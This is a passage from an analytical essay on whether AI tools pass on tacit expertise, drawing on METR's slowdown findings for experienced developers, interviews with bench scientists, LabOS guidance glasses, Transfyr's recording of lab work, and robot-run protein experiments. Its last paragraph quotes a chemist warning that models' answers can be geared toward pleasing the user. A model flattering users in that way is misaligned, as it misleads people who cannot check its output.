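S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without it) − 1

They estimated S at 0.19, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 when the developer could use AI. The difference was 34 per cent before they adjusted for task difficulty. Judging by the developers' own predictions, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

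The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output, and doing nothing visible on the screen.

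Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One, which they call implicit repository context, is what experienced developers know about a project's code but have not documented. One developer said that AI often behaved like a new contributor and made its changes in the wrong place. Another said that the model lacked the information that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, and that this information was "very hard to give" to the model.

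The reason for keeping that line is relational knowledge, since a one-sentence code comment would explain it. But the developer would have to think to write the comment before the model deleted the line, and an old project may contain thousands of such lines. Knowing where a change belongs, or what the other developers will accept, seems closer to collective knowledge. People learn it by contributing for years and seeing which of their changes survive review.

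The evidence for this explanation is mainly what the developers said, and nobody varied how much context the AI received. The other four likely causes were the developers' overconfidence in AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the unreliability of the tools. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and usually read every line of those they kept. A tool that makes many mistakes would slow them down even if it had all the context.

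Some of the mistakes also had nothing to do with unwritten knowledge. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke code style rules. Projects usually write down at least some of these requirements.

The results for different tasks give the explanation some indirect support. Developers lost more time with AI on the kinds of task they knew best. On unfamiliar tasks, some found it very useful. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours the first time he worked with Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone records a change to the code. Another learned from the AI that his own project contained a useful testing function he had never heard of. The AI could find this local knowledge because it was in the code. These comparisons involve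 few tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the researchers no longer trusted its data to show how much AI was helping. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that many developers had become so used to AI that they did not want to do tasks without it. A randomized experiment needs participants who will accept either condition.

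METR still published estimates of how AI changed the time developers took to complete tasks. For developers returning from the first trial, the estimate was 18 per cent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits, it was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero change, and Bowley criticises posts that report the first estimate as proof of an 18 per cent gain in productivity.

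The true gain may well be larger than these figures, because developers withheld the tasks for which they most wanted AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but does not affect the other six. AI reduces the average time from 60 minutes to 48, a saving of 20 per cent. If she leaves those four tasks out of the experiment because she refuses to do them without AI, the researchers will measure no saving.

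The blogger TFD found some sign of this variation in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). In METR's data, AI reduced task time by about 6 per cent overall, but by about 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers in the first trial had been wrong about whether AI helped them, but by late 2025 their predictions may have been a better guide to where it would help.

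METR concluded that AI tools from late 2025 probably sped up open-source developers, but it could not determine from its data by how much. Participants in a survey that METR (2026) published in May typically reported that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt these figures. Its own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

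The 2025 slowdown is a good result about those tools and those developers, but it would be a mistake to cite it as the effect of AI on experienced programmers today. As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published a trial with a new design. If the same people are now faster with AI, newer tools may be better at working out a project's context from its code, or they may make fewer mistakes. The follow-up cannot show which explanation is right.

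### Who already had the knowledge

| Study | Who had the unwritten knowledge | What the AI system had | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The best support agents | Their past chats, labelled by outcome | Beginners gained most and the best agents gained little |
| Cho and colleagues | Expert tutors | Their replies to pupils' mistakes, beside novices' replies | Novices wrote more caring replies |
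| Becker and colleagues | The developers using the AI | The project's code, but not the reasons behind all of it | Developers took 19 per cent longer |

In the first two studies, the AI system drew on records of experts at work and conveyed something from them to people who knew less. In the third, the users had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, so they had to correct its output or supply the missing context. This could explain the different results, but so could the users' experience alone, since the best support agents also gained almost nothing, even though their assistant was trained on records of their own job.

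Both workplace studies found that AI helped less where people already had the relevant knowledge. They looked at how results varied with what people had done before, so this evidence does not rely on comparing novices with experts. Among topics that were equally common overall, support agents with the assistant saved about 15 per cent of their time on those they had met least often and 10 per cent on those they had met most often. Developers likewise did worse with AI on the tasks they knew best.

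This seems to contradict the prediction drawn from Polanyi that skilled people should benefit more from the same advice. But the assistant's advice came partly from the best agents, so little of it was new to them. A fair test would need advice new to both beginners and experts.

The developers' projects did contain a large record of expert behaviour, averaging about 20,000 recorded changes each. Nobody had trained the AI on that history, whereas the support company's supplier had trained its assistant on labelled chats. Becker and colleagues think that training a model on a particular repository might make developers faster. The history may not be enough, however, because it often doesn't record why a developer kept an odd line of code.

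Two further trials could separate local knowledge from experience. In one, experienced developers would use AI on a large project that was new to them. In the other, developers would use AI on their own projects, but half of them would first write down the context they thought the AI lacked. If the notes made the AI much more useful, most of the missing knowledge would have been relational. If the notes made little difference, the developers might have left out what mattered most, or the AI might have failed for another reason. The researchers would need to look at the AI's mistakes to find out which.

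## Scientists using AI for hands-on work

A programmer can give an AI system almost everything she works on, because it is already text. People who work with their hands have to describe their work to the system, photograph it or show it on video. *Beyond the Desk* reports on interviews about AI use with 12 scientists who do physical work in laboratories and in the field.

### Twelve practitioners

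The researchers found participants by emailing scientists, asking people they knew and having participants suggest others. Seven were university students and five worked in industry. Their fields ranged from nuclear fusion to primate cognition, and they had between 2 and 28 years of experience. Most showed the researchers around their workplaces and acted out their usual work, but the researchers did not watch any real experiments.

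Five participants used AI every day, mostly for desk work such as writing code and planning experiments. In one of the few exceptions, a primate researcher who builds his own equipment in the field asked ChatGPT's voice assistant which blade would cut acrylic glass. He lacked relational knowledge, since any carpenter could have told him the answer.

The reason participants gave most often for not using AI in physical work was the cost of a mistake. One neuroscientist spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices he implants in their brains, and a single operation can take 8 to 16 hours. If bad advice kills the rat, he loses months of work. He asks himself how much time AI would save and how much it would cost him if it were wrong. Let h be the hours that an answer saves, p the chance that it is wrong and ruins the experiment, and L the hours lost if it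 does. Asking is worthwhile if

h > p × L

If an answer saves half an hour and a rat's death wastes 1,000 hours of work, the neuroscientist should ask AI only if fewer than 1 answer in 2,000 is ruinous. A baker who would lose a two-hour batch of dough can accept up to 1 ruinous answer in 4. An expert's refusal to use AI is therefore weak evidence that its advice is poor, and we can infer little from it about novices who can fail without losing much. Participants in Active Site's trial, for instance, could repeat each task as often as they liked.

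The second barrier was the workplace. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean room because they might contaminate it. The neuroscientist keeps phones out of his experiment room because Wi-Fi can interfere with his recordings, and the primate researcher worries that a bright screen will distract the animals.

The third barrier was that AI lacks the tacit knowledge of human scientists, but the examples describe several different problems. A student who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes could not describe a robot's movements in words well enough for ChatGPT to help. A video might have solved that problem. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and finds that software is still far behind him. Models have learned to recognise human faces from labelled pictures, so they may learn to tell chimpanzees apart without anyone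 describing the animals' faces. A fusion scientist's example fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge better. He said there is often no clear right or wrong about whether data are good enough, so he has to judge what is acceptable.

Each participant also sketched an ideal assistant. The researchers grouped the sketches into five uses.

| Proposed use | Example from the interviews | What it would make up for |
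|---|---|---|
| Keeping the laboratory's knowledge | Telling a colleague that someone had trouble at this step, and how they solved it | Relational knowledge that nobody passed on |
| Watching over tasks | Sounding an alarm when someone leaves an incubator door open | Lapses of attention |
| Watching over the scientist | Warning someone whose heart rate has been high for two days before they start delicate work | Tiredness and stress |
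| Scouting in the field | Sending a drone to find the animals | Long walks |
| Doing physical chores | Lifting heavy glass panels | Strength and steady hands |

Most of these would help people use a skill they already have more reliably, and only the first is mainly about passing knowledge to someone who lacks it. Most participants also wanted an assistant that stays in the background until someone asks for help. A materials scientist said a robot telling her she had missed something "would drive me nuts". Several participants, however, wanted a warning before a serious mistake.

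The interviews are good evidence about what makes AI awkward to use at a bench, but they can't measure uplift because nobody timed a task or compared results with and without AI. People can be wrong about whether AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial were. The participants also mostly discussed chatbots, and the researchers think people strongly opposed to AI were unlikely to volunteer.

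### Glasses that check each step

Cong, Smerkous and colleagues (2025), in *LabOS*, describe a system that several of the interviewed scientists might have recognised from their own sketches. A team at Stanford and Princeton built it with partners including the chipmaker NVIDIA. It works as follows:

1. A scientist loads a written procedure, and a pair of smart glasses displays it one step at a time.
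2. A camera on the glasses sends the wearer's view to a computer in clips of 5 to 10 seconds, at four frames a second.
3. A vision-language model, an AI system that takes in pictures as well as text, works out which step the wearer is on and compares the clip with the procedure.
4. If the two differ, for example because the wearer has touched something that should stay sterile or cut a waiting time short, the glasses show or speak a warning and a correction.

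The system can therefore offer a kind of correction that used to require an experienced colleague at the bench. It can respond to what the wearer is doing at that moment, and Gascoigne and Thornton thought "like this" depends on that context. But the camera captures a frame only every quarter of a second, so it may miss a quick flick of the wrist, and it can't register how hard someone is pressing. The system should therefore be better at catching a skipped step or the wrong tube than at correcting a fast movement. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a warning that flashes before the wearer makes a mistake. The system can give that warning if she holds the wrong tube for several seconds, but it can't do so for a mistake that lasts only a second.

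Cong and colleagues filmed more than 200 laboratory sessions, had experts label the errors and tested whether four general-purpose AI models of the time could find them. Even the better models scored only about 2 out of 5. The team then trained its own model on laboratory videos and reports that the largest version detected errors with more than 90 per cent accuracy on videos held back from training.

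Those videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so the result may not carry over to a laboratory with different benches and equipment. Even a highly accurate model can raise many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose a two-hour session contains 720 ten-second clips, 20 of which show a mistake, and the model correctly classifies 90 per cent of the clips with mistakes and 90 per cent of those without. It will catch 18 mistakes and raise 70 false alarms. The wearer will get a warning about every 80 seconds, and four out of five will be wrong. An expert would soon learn to ignore the warnings, but a novice might obey them. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, points out that a confident error at the bench can waste hours and lead people to improvise unsafely.

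### The test with junior scientists

The makers of LabOS also report testing whether the glasses can pass on skill. Experienced scientists wore them while making cancer cells produce more of a particular protein for immunotherapy research. The system recorded how they worked and then guided junior scientists through the same task. Cong and colleagues say the junior scientists achieved "over 80% efficiency". Cong told Scientific American that after a week of training with LabOS their results were identical to those of the experts, and that he "couldn't tell the difference as a professor".

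If this is right, people with little experience of a task did it well after a short time, which is the goal of passing on tacit knowledge. But the size of the uplift is unknown, because no group of junior scientists did the task without the glasses. The glasses added about 5 percentage points if similar people would have reached 75 per cent with the written procedure and a week of practice, but about 60 points if they would have reached only 20 per cent. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned cell culture, so it would be unwise to assume that the success rate without the glasses is close to zero.

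Cong and colleagues do not give the number of junior scientists or their previous experience. The junior scientists may have spent years in laboratories, unlike the novices in the trials. If there were only three, their results would be weak evidence even if all of them succeeded, because a method that works for only 37 per cent of people would produce that result 1 time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Cong, who judged the results to be identical, also leads the project, whereas the judges in Active Site's trial did not know which group a sample came from.

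No one outside the project appears to have published a test of LabOS on novices. Kourosh Darvish, a Toronto researcher who was not involved in the project, told Scientific American that the work was promising but that the field needs shared standards and validation. Stanford University lists the technology for licensing as a "Lab Prototype". *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) presents a second system based on goggles and raises a similar difficulty, because some of the system's developers also ran all the experiments, analysed the videos and scored the system. Inventors normally test their own prototypes, but independent tests are still needed to establish uplift.

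A proper trial would compare the glasses with the same procedure on paper and with an ordinary video of the expert, since novices in Active Site's trial rated video highly. All participants would also repeat the task later without the glasses, to test whether they had learned the skill.

For now, a useful demonstration has to start with a person who can do the task. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested whether eight leading models could generate instructional videos of laboratory work from scratch. The videos often showed the correct objects in a convincing room, but left out actions, put them in the wrong order or hid them from view, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors.

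### Recording everything at the bench

Transfyr, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also films scientists at work, but mainly to find out what they do. When The New York Times (2026) visited its laboratory in August, most of the scientists wore small cameras on headbands, and three more cameras pointed down at each workstation. The scientists described their work quietly into microphones instead of writing in notebooks. The company also collects data from the equipment and tracks supplies, down to the batch numbers on boxes of gloves, in case fumes from a glove affect an experiment. AI models identify the objects and actions in the recordings and write a description of each few seconds of recording.

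Transfyr's founders want to explain why an experiment works for one person and fails for another who follows the same written procedure. Renee Wegrzyn, a founder, had to reduce three years of her research to a three-page paper. According to SynBioBeta's *Transfyr Launches Physical AI Platform for Science with $25M Seed Funding*, she was the first director of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, and her co-founder Anna Marie Wagner was head of AI at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Wagner told The New York Times that when a procedure fails after a drug company hands it to a manufacturer, each side blames the other, and the mistakes are very expensive.

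The newspaper's best example is Charlie Low, a technician whose colleagues admire her "magic hands". The recordings showed that she was letting a chemical reaction run for 120 seconds instead of the prescribed 90, because she started her timer late. She didn't know she was doing this, and the extra time improved the result.

Low's late timer is more like the baker's hot oven than a case of knowing more than one can tell, because she was not responding to the reaction. It fits what Collins, in his study of the sapphire measurements, called unrecognised knowledge. Now that somebody has noticed it, a single line in the procedure will pass it on. Recording is well suited to finding details like this because it doesn't rely on the expert to know what matters. It is less suited to skills that depend on touch.

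Recording a detail also doesn't establish that it matters. If Transfyr compared successful and failed experiments on 200 unimportant details, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, about 10 would appear to matter by chance. Someone then has to test each candidate by deliberately changing it, for instance by running the reaction for 90 seconds and for 120 and comparing the results. Wagner says that even well-trained scientists vary to a degree that is "pretty jaw-dropping", so there will be many candidates to test.

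All the results in the report come from the company or from people who have worked with it. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication at the University of Virginia who is not involved, likes the attempt to record everything but wants proof that it improves science. He suggested tracking half of the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing progress. This would be much better evidence than any single discovery about a timer. But scientists would probably apply what they learned from the tracked experiments to the others, which would hide some of the benefit. Tracking every experiment in 25 of the laboratories and none in the other 25 would avoid this, but the two groups of laboratories may differ in other ways.

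Collins told the newspaper that he was optimistic about Transfyr because it works on molecular biology, which he and Thorne also gave as an example of a field where machines could contribute. He doubted that the company would reveal much in fields where scientists disagree even about which experiments are worth doing. A camera can record a relational detail that everyone overlooked, but it can't supply a consensus that scientists haven't reached.

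### Robots in place of trained hands

A person using glasses or recordings still does the work, but in a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an AI system designed experiments for producing a protein more cheaply and robots carried them out. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that they tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months. The cost of producing the protein fell by about 40 per cent compared with an earlier result from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, which Jewett called "a pretty big deal".

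Robots prepared the mixtures, so nobody needed a steady hand, and nobody had to choose the mixtures one by one. The robots measure liquids in their own way, as the bread machine kneads in its own way, without anyone having put a good technician's skill into words. The project is therefore evidence that some laboratory work can do without somatic knowledge, but not that AI has made that knowledge explicit. The 40 per cent figure compares the project with an earlier published result, so it doesn't measure uplift. That would take a comparison with a team of scientists who had the same robots and the same number of tests but no AI system. Without one, we can't separate the value of the AI's choices from the value of testing 36,000 mixtures.

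People still had to equip the laboratory, decide that cheaper protein was the goal and judge whether the comparison with Stanford was fair. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for controlling laboratory robots, suggests what other work remains for people. The model can attempt a fixed procedure in simulation, but it doesn't revise the procedure in response to measurements, replace an ingredient or decide when the experiment has achieved its aim. Real laboratories also have equipment that drifts out of adjustment, materials that vary and a risk of contamination. OpenAI's system went further by choosing what to test next, but a contaminated batch could mislead it as easily as it could mislead a person.

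Someone also has to notice when a robot goes wrong. A technician in the room can sometimes do this by ear, for example when a tube hits the floor. *LabRobFail* (2026) tested whether AI models could detect failures from recordings of robots in a chemistry laboratory. Four small models that anyone can download did so with an accuracy of 47 to 60 per cent, and they correctly identified when the failure happened in less than 14 per cent of cases. Larger models may well do better.

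One of the scientists in *Beyond the Desk* said his workplace had considered having an AI system place fragile clusters of living cells under a microscope, but left the job to people partly because of such surprises. If a person drops a pipette, he said, she puts down what she is holding, replaces the pipette and considers whether to change her gloves, all without a plan. He added that some tasks in his laboratory happen only once, so it isn't worth training a machine to do them. The economists' rule for codifying knowledge applies here too, since the fixed cost of setting up a robot is easy to justify for 36,000 similar mixtures but very hard for one.

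A novice using an automated laboratory could therefore get results on routine tasks that would otherwise require a trained experimenter, but would depend on the laboratory's staff for anything unusual. The novice would also have to know whether to believe the results. In an interview with Béchard (2026), the chemist Gabriel Gomes advises scientists to accept an AI system's output only if they can check it. He warns that models' answers can be geared too much toward pleasing the user, which is a problem "if you don't know what you don't know".
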